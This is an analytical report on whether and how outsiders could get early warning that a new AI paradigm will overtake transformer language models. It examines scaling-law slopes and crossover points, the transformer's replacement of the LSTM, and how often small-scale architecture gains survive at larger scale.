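# Early signs that a new AI paradigm could overtake the current one

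## What overtaking means and what makes a good warning sign

The strongest AI systems at the end of 2026 are large language models, neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Their developers have improved them for most of a decade mainly by adding computing power and data, and the method still works. Some prominent researchers nevertheless expect a different approach to eventually overtake them. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has said that scaling language models will not produce human-level AI. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, gives roughly even odds that "one or two big ideas" are still missing. Both views appear in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer.

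If the doubters are right, a different approach could start far behind the leader and then overtake it. Outsiders might get some warning from small experiments that improve unusually fast, systems that learn from less data, new theory, or odd patterns in hiring and computer purchases. How useful that warning would be depends first on what counts as overtaking.

### Paradigm, incumbent, challenger

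A paradigm is a basic way of building AI systems: the kind of model, how it learns, and what it learns from. People use the word for both large and small changes. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* arranges the history as a family tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots tuned on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason step by step in 2024. A successor that branched off after 2022 would be closely related to today's chatbots. One that branched off before 2017 would share little with them except deep learning, and that is roughly where LeCun thinks the field went wrong. This report uses "paradigm" for changes about as basic as the transformer, which changed the network itself, whereas the steps of 2022 and 2024 changed how developers train and use the same network.

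The incumbent paradigm is the transformer-based language model, trained on large amounts of data and then by reinforcement learning. The transformer's central operation, attention, lets a model use all the text so far when it predicts the next word. Reinforcement learning is trial and error with rewards. Developers first used it to train models to give responses that human raters liked. Increasingly, they give models tasks with checkable answers, such as code and proofs, and reward correct answers. The publication *Transformer* credits this second use with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, though most of the models' knowledge still comes from human text.

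Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* found that the largest and most capable models with public weights, from DeepSeek R1 to MiniMax-M2, all used the incumbent design, the standard transformer. The design has also spread beyond text. The model page *Gemma 4 31B* describes a 2026 Google model that processes images and sound in the same transformer as words. The leading American laboratories do not publish their designs, so outsiders can only guess how far they have drifted from the standard.

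A challenger is a different paradigm that is weaker today and might pass the incumbent. Four kinds attract most of the attention:

- **World models** learn, often from video, how an environment changes and what an agent's actions would do to it; LeCun's AMI Labs and Fei-Fei Li's World Labs both work on them.
- **Reinforcement learning without human data** starts from nothing and learns by trial and error alone, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did with chess; David Silver, who worked on AlphaZero, founded Ineffable Intelligence to extend the idea.
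- **Brain-like learning algorithms** would copy the way the human brain, and above all its cortex, learns from little experience.
- **Neurosymbolic systems** combine neural networks with explicit concepts and rules that a program can manipulate; Unreasonable Labs is one company building them.

These approaches are not sharply separated from the current paradigm. *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Li calls "world model" one of the most overloaded terms in AI and that LeCun says it is quickly becoming a buzzword. LeCun uses it to mean something that lets an agent predict the consequences of its own actions. Language models may have world models too. According to Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models*, the leading ones have absorbed an implicit sense of the world from their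 training data. The experimental evidence is mixed. In 2022 researchers trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board, and found a representation of the board inside the network. A later team trained transformers to give near-flawless driving directions in New York, but found an internal map full of impossible streets. So the label on a company or a paper is poor evidence of a different paradigm, and one has to look at the model and its training.

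### Three ways a challenge can end

A challenger can replace the incumbent, it can end up as a component of the incumbent, or it can fade. Only replacement is overtaking.

The transformer is the most recent example of one paradigm replacing another. Before 2017, the standard tool for language was the recurrent neural network, which reads text in order and keeps a compressed summary of what it has read. Transformers beat it first in machine translation, then became the standard architecture for language models.

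Absorption is easier to miss, and recurrent networks are also an example of it. In December 2023 a new recurrent design called Mamba became widely known for raising the question of whether models needed full attention at all. The early models were hard to implement and, according to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, "fell over a bit when scaled up". Recurrent layers then returned as parts of transformers. Qwen 3.5, Kimi Linear and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano all mix them with attention layers, and the same newsletter puts the chance that one of the three leading closed models does something similar at about 50%. Reinforcement learning was absorbed on a larger scale. It was DeepMind's main line of research before language models took over, seemed to have lost, and is now a stage in training them.

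Classifying such cases takes some judgement. Olmo Hybrid, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, counts as absorption even though three in every four of its layers are recurrent. The model still relies on attention in the remaining quarter, and it learns from much the same text as its all-transformer sibling, by the same next-word prediction. Two of the three parts of the paradigm are therefore unchanged, and the developers who led before the change can adopt it without starting over.

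A challenger that fades can recover later. The perceptron, a simple brain-inspired network from the late 1950s, had lost out by 1971 to programs built from hand-written rules, but every large language model today descends from it. Any judgment that a challenger has failed should therefore include the date it was made.

Early on, the three outcomes look much the same. In each, a small system does something well that the incumbent does badly or expensively, and a group of able people believe it will grow. An outsider could not have told from the excitement over Mamba in 2023 whether recurrent layers would replace attention, be combined with it, or disappear. It also matters whether the incumbent is still improving. Astral Codex Ten argues that laboratories have little reason to risk a new paradigm while language models still improve with scale, and would turn to existing proposals only if that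 improvement stopped. On that view, a promising challenger could go unadopted for years for reasons unrelated to its merits.

### Loss, compute and the shape of the curve

Much of the evidence about challengers comes as curves, so it helps to have one in view. The loss is a model's prediction error, and lower is better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates the two. In its simplest form it reads

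$$L(C) = E + \frac{K}{C^{a}}$$

where *L* is the loss and *C* the compute. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited resources, since no model can predict text perfectly. The constant *K* sets how high the curve starts, and the scaling exponent *a* sets how steeply it falls. Subtract *E*, plot the rest on logarithmic axes, and the curve becomes a straight line with slope −*a*. With an exponent of 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the remaining avoidable error.

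A new method can improve either the constant or the exponent, with very different consequences. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. If only the constant improves, the gain is the same at every scale. If the exponent rises from *a* to *b*, setting the two avoidable losses equal shows that the gain grows in proportion to the old method's compute raised to the power 1 − *a*/*b*. An incumbent with an exponent of 0.10 might face two hypothetical rivals, one with a constant about 10 percent lower and another with an exponent of 0.12 but a worse start.

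| Compute the incumbent uses | Gain from the better constant | Gain from the better exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 3× | 0.3× |
| 10^21 FLOP | 3× | 1× |
| 10^24 FLOP | 3× | 3× |
| 10^27 FLOP | 3× | 10× |

The first rival has a constant advantage over the incumbent, which is visible even in the smallest experiment. Only the second starts behind and then overtakes. It needs about three times the incumbent's compute in the top row of the table, needs the same amount at the crossover in the second row, and is ten times more efficient in the bottom row.

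There are real examples of both. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers and hybrids on identical data at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It then fitted a version of the curve with separate terms for model size and quantity of data. The exponents were statistically indistinguishable, but the constant on data was lower for the hybrid, at 83.7 against 94.9 for the transformer when both shared the same exponents. This head start is useful in practice, since a 7-billion-parameter hybrid matched its transformer counterpart's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after training on 49 percent less text. However, an incumbent can simply adopt this kind of gain.

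The older transition from recurrent networks to transformers looks different. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared how much compute small transformers and small LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks before 2017, needed to reach the same loss. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much at an easy target and 29 times as much at a harder one, and the estimated gap at 2017 compute levels was about 77 times. The gap grew because the LSTMs' loss fell more slowly as compute increased. Removing a modern transformer's later refinements barely changed how quickly its loss fell with compute, and most of the refinements measured individually reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The researchers caution that better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better.

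Earlier work found even less change in the exponents. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) concluded that better architectures lower the curve without making it steeper. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted historical data and found that changing exponents made a negligible contribution. Its disagreement with Gundlach's team is partly due to method, since Gundlach's team ran controlled experiments while the 2024 paper inferred the effect from published results that varied in many ways at once. Either way, steeper curves are rare. Whether they are found may also depend on what scale researchers work at. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods that favour large scale because they were scaling up, and that researchers held to a fixed budget might find methods that favour small runs.

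The more consequential kind of improvement is harder to see early. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a gain that grows with scale can look modest in small experiments, and that some methods might even perform worse at small scale but better at larger scale.

### Judging a warning sign

Weather forecasters have graded their warnings for decades, and their three measures carry over well. The US National Weather Service tracks the share of each tornado's path that a warning covered, the share of warnings that no tornado followed, and the time between warning and tornado. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, list the official targets as at least 72 percent detection, at most 71 percent false alarms, and at least 13 minutes of lead time. A service can meet this false-alarm target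 even if about seven in ten of its warnings are wrong.

For AI paradigms, detection is the share of real overtakings that the sign precedes. The false-alarm rate is the share of the sign's appearances that no overtaking follows. If the incumbent absorbs the challenger, the sign was a false alarm, even if the challenger's ideas prove valuable. Lead time runs from when outsiders can first see the sign to when the challenger passes the incumbent, so time during which a laboratory keeps a result private doesn't count.

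How early a warning looks depends on how its lead time is measured. For one Texas tornado in 2022, the warning went out seven minutes after touchdown. Its lead time was zero when measured to touchdown, but 2.65 minutes by the official method, which averages over every minute of the tornado's path. Similarly, counting from a challenger's first paper to its commercial success can make almost any sign look early.

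The measures of a good warning sign trade off against each other, so a sign can do well on one and badly on another. After the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011, forecasters seem to have raised their threshold for issuing a warning. False alarms fell slightly, but more tornadoes struck without warning and lead times shrank. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause, though they note that earlier research fits this explanation. Observers of AI face the same trade-off. Waiting until a challenger beats the best language models at full scale will almost never produce a false alarm, but it leaves no lead time. Reacting to every promising small experiment may give years of warning, but most of those warnings will be wrong.

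False alarms are a bigger problem when overtaking is rare. Suppose one of twenty challengers overtakes. A sign that appears before that success and in five of the nineteen failures detects every success, but five of its six appearances are false alarms. Tornado forecasters can estimate their detection rates from about 1,400 tornadoes a year. Language modelling has had one clear replacement in the past decade, so any detection rate for a sign in AI is based on a handful of cases.

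The sharpest disagreement is over how much warning there would be. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, argues in *Foom and Doom 1* that a new paradigm might need only zero to thirty person-years of research to get from its first impressive results to superintelligence, which would leave outsiders almost no warning. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to the post, expects weaker versions to come first, probably mixed with language models and running on very large computers. He therefore expects the transition to be visible for between six months and several years.

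## Steeper scaling curves in small experiments

A steeper scaling curve is the most direct sign that a new paradigm could overtake the current one. If the challenger's loss falls faster with compute and both curves keep their shape, the challenger must eventually pass the incumbent. A few dozen small training runs are enough to draw both curves. But when the curves are nearly parallel, it is hard to predict where they will cross, because a small change in either slope moves the crossing point a long way.

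### Where two curves cross

Most papers write the scaling law introduced above with a constant *A* and an exponent α:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

*E* is the floor, and everything above it is the reducible loss. Ten times more compute divides the reducible loss by 10^α.

The floor reflects how unpredictable the text itself is, so two methods that learn from the same text should share it. Give the incumbent the constants *A*₁ and α₁ and the challenger *A*₂ and α₂. At the crossover the two losses are equal, the floor cancels, and what is left gives the crossover compute *C**:

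$$A_1 C^{-\alpha_1} = A_2 C^{-\alpha_2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad C^{*} = \left(\frac{A_2}{A_1}\right)^{1/(\alpha_2-\alpha_1)}$$

In practice it is easier to start from some budget *C*₀ at which somebody has trained both. If *r* is the challenger's reducible loss divided by the incumbent's at that budget, then

$$\frac{C^{*}}{C_0} = r^{\,1/(\alpha_2-\alpha_1)}$$

Suppose a research group trains the incumbent and the challenger with 10^18 FLOP each, which one modern GPU can perform in a few hours. The challenger's reducible loss is 20 percent higher, but its scaling exponent is 0.07 against the incumbent's 0.05. Because the exponents differ by 0.02, the curves cross at 1.2^(1/0.02) = 1.2^50, or about 9,100, times as much compute, which is near 10^22 FLOP.

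At the scale of the experiment, this challenger looks much worse than the incumbent, which could match its result with about one thirty-eighth of the compute. Beyond the crossover compute *C**, the challenger is more efficient. Its compute-equivalent gain when trained with compute *C* is (*C*/*C**) raised to the power α₂/α₁ − 1, which here is 0.4. To match a challenger trained with 10,000 times the crossover compute, the incumbent would need about 40 times as much compute as the challenger. (If the incumbent has 10,000 times the crossover compute, the challenger can match it with a fourteenth as much.) Ten thousand times the crossover compute is about 10^26 FLOP, which Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) gives as the size of today's training runs.

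All of this assumes the group has measured the exponents correctly. In the table, the 20 percent deficit at 10^18 FLOP stays fixed and only the true difference in exponents changes.

| Difference in exponents | Challenger's deficit at 10^20 FLOP | Extra compute needed to reach the crossover | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15% | 83 million times | about 10^26 FLOP |
| 0.02 | 9% | 9,100 times | about 10^22 FLOP |
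| 0.03 | 5% | 440 times | about 4×10^20 FLOP |

Small experiments can give decent evidence that a crossover is coming but almost none about the scale at which it will happen. To estimate that scale, a group that extends its experiments a hundredfold, to 10^20 FLOP, has to tell a deficit of 15 percent from one of 9 or 5 percent. If it mistakes 15 percent for 5, it will expect the crossover just past its own largest run when the real one is at the frontier of the whole industry. The starting deficit also matters a great deal. With the original exponents, a starting deficit of 10 percent instead of 20 would put the crossover near 10^20 FLOP.

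### The transformer against the LSTM

The transformer's overtaking of the LSTM is the clearest real case that shows up as a steeper scaling curve. Gundlach and colleagues published the best measurement of it in November 2025 and have since revised it. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When the team tested the main innovations on small models and added estimates from other papers for the rest, it could account for less than a hundredfold gain. One possible explanation was that some innovations improve efficiency much more at large scale.

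To test this, they trained three families of models on C4, a standard collection of web text. The first was a modern transformer, and the second was a "retro" transformer in which they undid four later refinements, including changes to how the network encodes word order and how the learning rate varies during training. The third was an LSTM built to a strong 2017 recipe. They varied the networks' width to get transformers of about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of about 1.6 million to 20.5 million, all tiny by current standards. For each family, they tried eight learning rates at each of eleven widths. In the scaling runs, they trained every model on 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They then took the best losses from 10^16 FLOP upwards, subtracted a floor of 1.9, and fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes.

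The transformer's exponent was 0.093 and the LSTM's was 0.067. Because of this difference, the gap described earlier widens from 7.9 times at a loss 3.4 above the floor to 29 times at 2.5 above it, and to about 77 times when the lines are extended to 2017 compute levels.

The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one's. The later refinements also shifted the curve less than their separate gains would suggest. Multiplying those gains predicts that a modern transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as a retro one, but the measured figure was 1.33. Training a transformer with an older optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, also left the exponent about the same. Of the changes the team tested, only the switch from LSTM to transformer clearly altered the exponent.

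Unlike in the worked example, the challenger is already ahead in the smallest runs, and its lead widens with compute. The fitted lines would meet at around 10^13 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute at which the fit begins. Anyone who had drawn these curves in 2017 would have seen which method was winning without having to trust an extrapolation. Hardware was no obstacle, since the final runs took three days on eight V100s, which Nvidia introduced in the same year as the transformer. But the measurement came eight years late, so it is good evidence that the sign was there to find but not that anyone would have found it in time.

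The statistical error on the exponents is at most 0.001, but the extrapolations are much less certain. The team's reconstruction puts the total efficiency gain over the LSTM at 3,360 times by 2023, counting the transformer and everything after it. When the team made the gap between the exponents 25 percent larger or smaller, while holding the curve to its measured value at 10^16 FLOP, that total ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. The transformer is more efficient in every version, but the size of the gain was too uncertain to plan around.

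LSTMs might also have had a steeper scaling curve if they had been scaled up in a better way. Gundlach and colleagues tried one obvious alternative, a two-layer LSTM, but it performed worse at every size and had a shallower slope. They found very little earlier research on how to scale LSTMs, whereas the field spent years learning how to scale transformers. Any comparison between a popular method and a neglected one has this problem, and here it puts the LSTM at a disadvantage.

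A separate experiment on speech makes the result more believable. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained LSTMs and transformers to predict the next moments of sound, using 23,000 hours of voice commands recorded in people's homes. The loss approached the same floor for both architectures. The exponent was 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers, so halving the reducible loss took 63.5 times as much compute with an LSTM and 33.7 times as much with a transformer. Here the LSTM was better at small sizes, and the researchers projected that the transformer would become more efficient if the trends continued. These results show the pattern of the worked example in real data, except that the crossover was a forecast.

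The transformer gained more from its steeper slope in the text study than in the speech study. The compute-equivalent gain depends on the ratio of the exponents, which was about 1.4 for text and 1.2 for speech. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplied its advantage by about 2.4 for text but only 1.5 for speech. Droppo and Elibol describe a single learning-rate schedule for both architectures, so some of the gap they found may come from settings that suited one better. I would not read much into the exact figures of either study, but the steeper slope itself is harder to dismiss because two teams found it on different kinds of data.

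### How seldom the architecture changes the slope

Most other comparisons have found no such difference. The broadest early one, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, covered translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, and used about 50 years of GPU time. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu trained models on increasingly large portions of each dataset and measured how the error fell. The exponents ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 across tasks but hardly differed between models on the same task, so the task seemed to determine the slope.

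Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, reached much the same conclusion for machine translation. They trained two transformers and a hybrid, each with about 300 million parameters, on datasets ranging from half a million to 512 million sentence pairs. The hybrid used a transformer to read the source sentence and an LSTM to write the translation. The same scaling exponent, 0.285, fitted all three designs. The fitted constants imply that the hybrid needed only about 8 percent more data to match the comparable transformer, and that this percentage stayed the same at every scale as long as data was the bottleneck.

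In their experiments, only the data affected the exponent. Replacing human translations with another model's translations lowered it from about 0.27 to 0.20. A new paradigm that learns from a different kind of data might therefore have a better chance of a steeper curve than one that only changes the network's architecture.

Neither study rules out Gundlach and colleagues' finding, because both measured how loss falls with data, not compute. A method can use compute much better than its rival without using data any better. The hybrid was also half transformer, so it is a weak test of an LSTM alone. Bansal and colleagues say they do not know whether their result would hold for very different classes of architecture, which are the ones that matter for overtaking.

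*Algorithmic progress in language models* looked for changing slopes in the historical record by fitting several statistical accounts of the field's progress to 231 published language models. It judged each account by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. An account in which all progress came from changing exponents did about as badly as one with no progress at all, so the paper called the effect negligible. But in a less quoted result from the appendix, an account that gave transformers one set of exponents and all other networks another did nearly as well as the preferred one, so the data don't clearly show whether the slope steepened once, in 2017, or not at all.

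At 10^22 FLOP, the historical study estimates the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 6.6 times, with a range from 3.2 to 28, while Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 352 times at about the same compute. The estimates differ partly because the historical study assumes that a transformer lowers the reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale, so its method cannot detect an advantage that grows with scale. Epoch AI, the research group where most of that study's team worked, has since moved some way towards Gundlach and colleagues' view. Its *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that a handful of scale-dependent changes may explain much of the measured gain in efficiency, and adds that better data may explain much of what people have credited to algorithms.

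The largest recent test of a non-transformer design showed an advantage in the constant of the scaling law, not a steeper curve. *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, by Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), compares transformers with the xLSTM, a modernised LSTM from a group in Linz that includes Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors. They trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using up to 8.5×10^22 FLOP. The xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget, across more than four orders of magnitude. The abstract describes it as scaling "favorably", which could be misread as meaning a steeper curve.

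The xLSTM's scaling curve isn't steeper than the transformer's. With 22 tokens of text per parameter, the exponent was 0.047 for the xLSTM and 0.050 for the transformer. The xLSTM's exponent was also slightly lower at the four higher ratios where both were measured. These results give no support to the idea that the xLSTM's lead would grow. But differences of 0.001 to 0.003 are too small to conclude that the transformer would catch up, particularly as these fits leave out the loss floor.

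The constant advantage fairly clearly comes from the compute an xLSTM saves by not using attention. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the compute it needs grows with the square of the text's length, while an xLSTM's grows in proportion to the length. At 8,192 tokens, the text length in the main experiments, the saving allows a noticeably larger model for the same compute. When Beck and colleagues plotted loss against the number of parameters, the best models of both kinds fell close to a single line, so an xLSTM is about as good as a transformer of the same size but takes less compute to train. The saving grows with longer texts, which could matter a lot commercially, but a transformer can get part of it by replacing some of its attention layers, as Olmo Hybrid does. The comparison also used a plain transformer of the Llama 2 type, a weaker baseline than the current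 dominant design. Three of the five researchers, including Hochreiter, work at NXAI, the company that develops the xLSTM.

Even a method whose scaling curve really is steeper may not overtake the current paradigm. Forethought gives the example of the mixture of experts, a kind of transformer that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Gundlach and colleagues treated its gain as a constant factor of two. Forethought also cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One puts it at 7 times at 10^22 FLOP, the other at 20 times at 10^20 FLOP. These estimates are hard to reconcile, but if either is roughly right, the mixture of experts is a second case of real steepening. Developers built it into the transformer, so the steeper curve would have been a false sign that a new paradigm was about to replace the old one.

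### How to misread a slope

Real differences in slope are rare, so a reported one is quite likely to be a mistake. This mistake is easy to make in several ways.

One is to subtract the wrong floor. If the true floor is *E* and an experimenter subtracts *E*′, the apparent exponent at a given loss becomes

$$\alpha_{\text{apparent}} = \alpha \cdot \frac{L-E}{L-E'}$$

Scaling exponents are not comparable between papers that treat the loss floor differently. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the modern transformer has an exponent of 0.093 with a floor of 1.9 subtracted. At a loss of 4.4, which is 2.5 above that floor, the exponent would appear to be 0.053 if no floor were subtracted. The xLSTM paper's values of about 0.05 therefore do not mean that its models improved half as fast as this transformer.

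A small error in the estimated floor matters little when the loss is far above it. Gundlach and colleagues refitted their curves with floors from 1.6 to 2.2, and the exponents changed relatively little. The same error is serious for large models, whose loss is close to the floor. If a model's loss is 0.3 above the true floor, assuming a floor that is 0.1 too high makes the exponent look 1.5 times its true size. An uncertainty of 0.1 is realistic, since the estimates that Gundlach and colleagues collected for similar web text range from 1.68 to 2.01.

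The two methods might also have different floors. For instance, a challenger that discards some of the information in its input would have a higher floor. Suppose the incumbent's reducible loss at 10^18 FLOP in the worked example is 2.0 and the challenger's floor is 0.05 higher. The crossover then moves from about 10^22 to nearly 10^23 FLOP. That extra 0.05 would be very hard to notice in small runs.

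The measured slope also depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. In the Baidu translation experiments, two LSTM models of fixed size had exponents of 0.36 and 0.30 once the fit allowed for a limit on what each could learn. When the researchers let the model grow with the data, the exponent was about 0.13. Comparing a fixed-size challenger with a growing incumbent could therefore show a large difference in slope even if the two methods were identical.

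Another mistake is to fit a line over too narrow a range. Nearly any smooth curve looks straight over a factor of ten or so in compute, so a good fit there says little about what happens after another factor of a thousand. A better test is to predict results that weren't used in the fit. Bansal and colleagues did this on a modest scale when they fitted their law without one of their models and then correctly predicted that model's losses. Researchers working on a challenger could publish a predicted loss for a run ten or a hundred times larger, and then train the model.

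Covering a wide range takes a lot of compute, however. The xLSTM study used 3.2×10^23 FLOP in all, about thirty times as much as a single run at the worked example's crossover of 10^22 FLOP. A group with that much compute could skip the extrapolation and train the challenger at the crossover to see whether it wins. Slopes from small experiments are most useful to groups that lack the compute for this direct test, but those groups are also the least able to measure the slopes well.

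The most instructive mistake is scaling the baseline badly, because some of the best-resourced researchers in the field did this with the transformer itself. In 2020, a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most of any increase in compute on a larger model rather than more data, with model size growing as compute to the power 0.73 and data as compute to the power 0.27. In 2022, a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann, whose model was named Chinchilla, found that the two should grow about equally. For 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives about 41 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, while the version of the Chinchilla rule that Gundlach and colleagues use gives about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens.

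Later researchers traced Kaplan's result to several causes. The models were small, the parameter count left out the embeddings, and the learning rate warmup was the same length in every run, however short the run. None of these would look like an error on a graph. Getting every detail right is still hard. Beck and colleagues found that the best transformer size grew as compute to the power 0.575, somewhat above the Chinchilla result, but they could not afford to retune the training settings at every size.

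Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much compute Kaplan's rule wastes if the Chinchilla rule is correct. Between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, the waste is never more than about 20 percent. But Kaplan's rule uses 1.8 times the necessary compute at 10^21 FLOP and 3.7 times at 1.3×10^22 FLOP. A challenger in 2021 that was exactly as good as a well-scaled transformer at every size would therefore have tied with transformers built by Kaplan's rule in small experiments, then pulled steadily ahead. Its scaling curve would have looked steeper until the transformers' developers corrected their recipe.

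The choice of baseline can create the same illusion. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers seems to gain about 63 percent a year in efficiency when compared with an LSTM, but on the same assumptions it gains nothing over an ordinary transformer after an initial factor of two. A new paradigm's scaling curve is therefore informative only when compared with that of the current paradigm's best recipe, and outsiders do not have the leading laboratories' recipes.

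### Why a steeper method might go unnoticed

The risk discussed so far is seeing a slope that isn't there. Gwern Branwen, an essayist and longtime advocate of scaling, worries about the opposite error, that researchers overlook methods with good slopes because bad constants make them perform poorly at small scale.

The argument starts from the assumptions that designers build into a network. A convolutional network, long the standard tool for images, assumes that nearby pixels belong together and that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. It does not have to learn these facts, so it does well with little data and compute. A more general network has to learn them from examples. Its scaling curve has a worse constant, but the built-in assumptions help less as data grows, and the general network's slope may be as good or better. Researchers mostly choose methods by how they perform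 at the scale available to them today, so they keep improving the specialised design and leave the general one alone. Gwern's favourite example is the use of transformers for images, which around 2019 still looked less efficient than convolutional networks and mixtures of the two.

In the worked example, a laboratory that screens new ideas at 10^18 FLOP would find that the challenger wastes more than nine-tenths of its compute, and would drop it. A method that nobody works on also stays badly tuned, which can flatten an otherwise steep scaling curve and give researchers even less reason to work on it.

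The evidence on slopes limits the argument. If general and specialised designs usually have the same exponent, as in the translation experiments, then a method with a worse constant stays worse at every scale and researchers are right to ignore it. The speech experiments fit Gwern's account, since the LSTM led at small sizes and the transformer had the steeper slope, although the overtaking was only a projection. The text experiments do not fit it, because the transformer was ahead from the start. Gwern accepts that most existing architectures become much alike at scale, but is confident that far better ones, with better slopes and constants, remain to be found. It is also hard to say what would count against the argument. Gwern made the same case for networks built only from the simplest kind of layer, with no attention, and allowed about a decade before a lack of success would be a reason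 to worry.

Forethought gives a reason to think that a method with a steeper scaling curve would not be neglected for long. As training budgets rise, the method's advantage outgrows the harm from poor tuning. If nobody had discovered the transformer until 2026, even a very poor version would clearly beat the LSTM at current scales, perhaps by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000. This is reassuring mainly for people with access to those scales. A laboratory that tries an unfashionable idea in a large run could learn that it works long before anyone outside does, while published small experiments still show it losing.

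## How often small-scale gains have survived at larger scale

Researchers have proposed far more improvements to language models than developers have adopted. Nearly every proposal came with an experiment in which the new method beat the standard one, usually on a small model. Several teams have since re-tested such methods side by side, and their results are the best evidence of how reliable small-scale gains are.

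A gain may fail to reappear when someone else implements the method and compares it with a well-prepared baseline, or it may reappear but shrink as models grow. Many re-tests use a single model size, so they can detect only the first kind of failure. A low survival rate in these re-tests suggests that the original gains were unreliable, but it is weak evidence about the effect of scale.

### Changes to the transformer

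In the best-known re-test, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Fedus, Narang and colleagues rebuilt several dozen published modifications in one Google codebase and tested them at a single model size. Their baseline was a plain transformer with 223 million parameters, and they trained every variant on about 34 billion tokens. They kept the hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) almost entirely fixed because they thought a useful improvement should not depend on delicate tuning.

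Of the 51 variants in the main results, 15 reached a lower final loss than the plain transformer. Eight of the 15 had extra parameters, which tend to lower the loss anyway. The other seven were the same size as the baseline, but five of those were versions of one idea, the gated linear unit, which multiplies two transformed copies of a layer's input together. So only about three distinct ideas improved the transformer without enlarging it.

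The team checked whether faulty implementations or poorly chosen settings could explain the disappointing results. They asked the creators of 12 techniques to check the implementations, and all six who replied confirmed them. They also tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. Only two did better than the first attempt, and neither matched the baseline. The modifications that did help were often first developed in the same codebase the team used, so some published gains probably depend on undocumented implementation details.

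Passing this test was a useful sign of later adoption. Gated linear units and a simpler form of normalization, which also passed, are now standard in open models such as Llama and Qwen.

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, examined what happens as models grow. They trained more than 100 models with 15 million to 40 billion parameters and fitted a line to each architecture's loss against compute. The plain transformer had the steepest line, with a slope of 0.54. The slopes of the ten alternatives ranged from 0.08 to 0.50. (They fitted these lines differently from the scaling exponents in the previous section, so the numbers are not comparable.)

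Five of the alternatives had a lower loss than the plain transformer in their smallest versions, but only one of them still did at the largest size, and it used about 75 percent more compute. The gated linear unit's lead fell from 0.12 to zero. A network that replaced attention with lightweight convolutions, which combine only nearby words, was almost level with the transformer at the smallest size, 0.03 behind, but was 0.26 behind at the largest.

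These counts are rough, because the team did not match compute exactly at each size. They also acknowledge in a footnote that they scaled one design badly. The largest Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts, had a higher loss than a version with about half its compute, which helped give the design one of the lowest slopes in the study. Developers have since built mixtures of experts into very large transformers, so a reader who relied on the slopes in 2022 would have been wrong to dismiss the method.

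The most recent broad re-test is *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Tencent. The team compared 19 newer modifications with a baseline model of 1.2 billion parameters. They trained every model on the same 23 billion tokens with the same settings and scored each by its average accuracy on 12 tasks. To measure how much scores vary by chance, they trained the baseline three times with different random seeds, and its score varied by about 0.2 percentage points.

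Six modifications beat the baseline by more than twice that variation. But with 19 comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold, there would be a 62 percent chance of at least one apparent success even if none of the modifications had any effect. After a correction for this, only two successes remained, and five modifications were reliably worse than the baseline. When the team scaled up to 3 billion parameters, one of the two successes failed to train with any of three seeds.

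The results at 3 billion parameters are more encouraging. Seven modifications that had beaten the baseline at the smaller size, most of them by too little to pass the strict test, completed training at the larger one. All seven beat the baseline again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. However, Zhao and colleagues trained the larger baseline only once, so if that run scored low by chance, all seven gains would be overstated. The ranking also changed almost completely. The best of the seven at 1.2 billion parameters came sixth at 3 billion, while the two weakest came first and third. Small tests therefore seem better at predicting whether a modification will help at larger scale than how much it will help.

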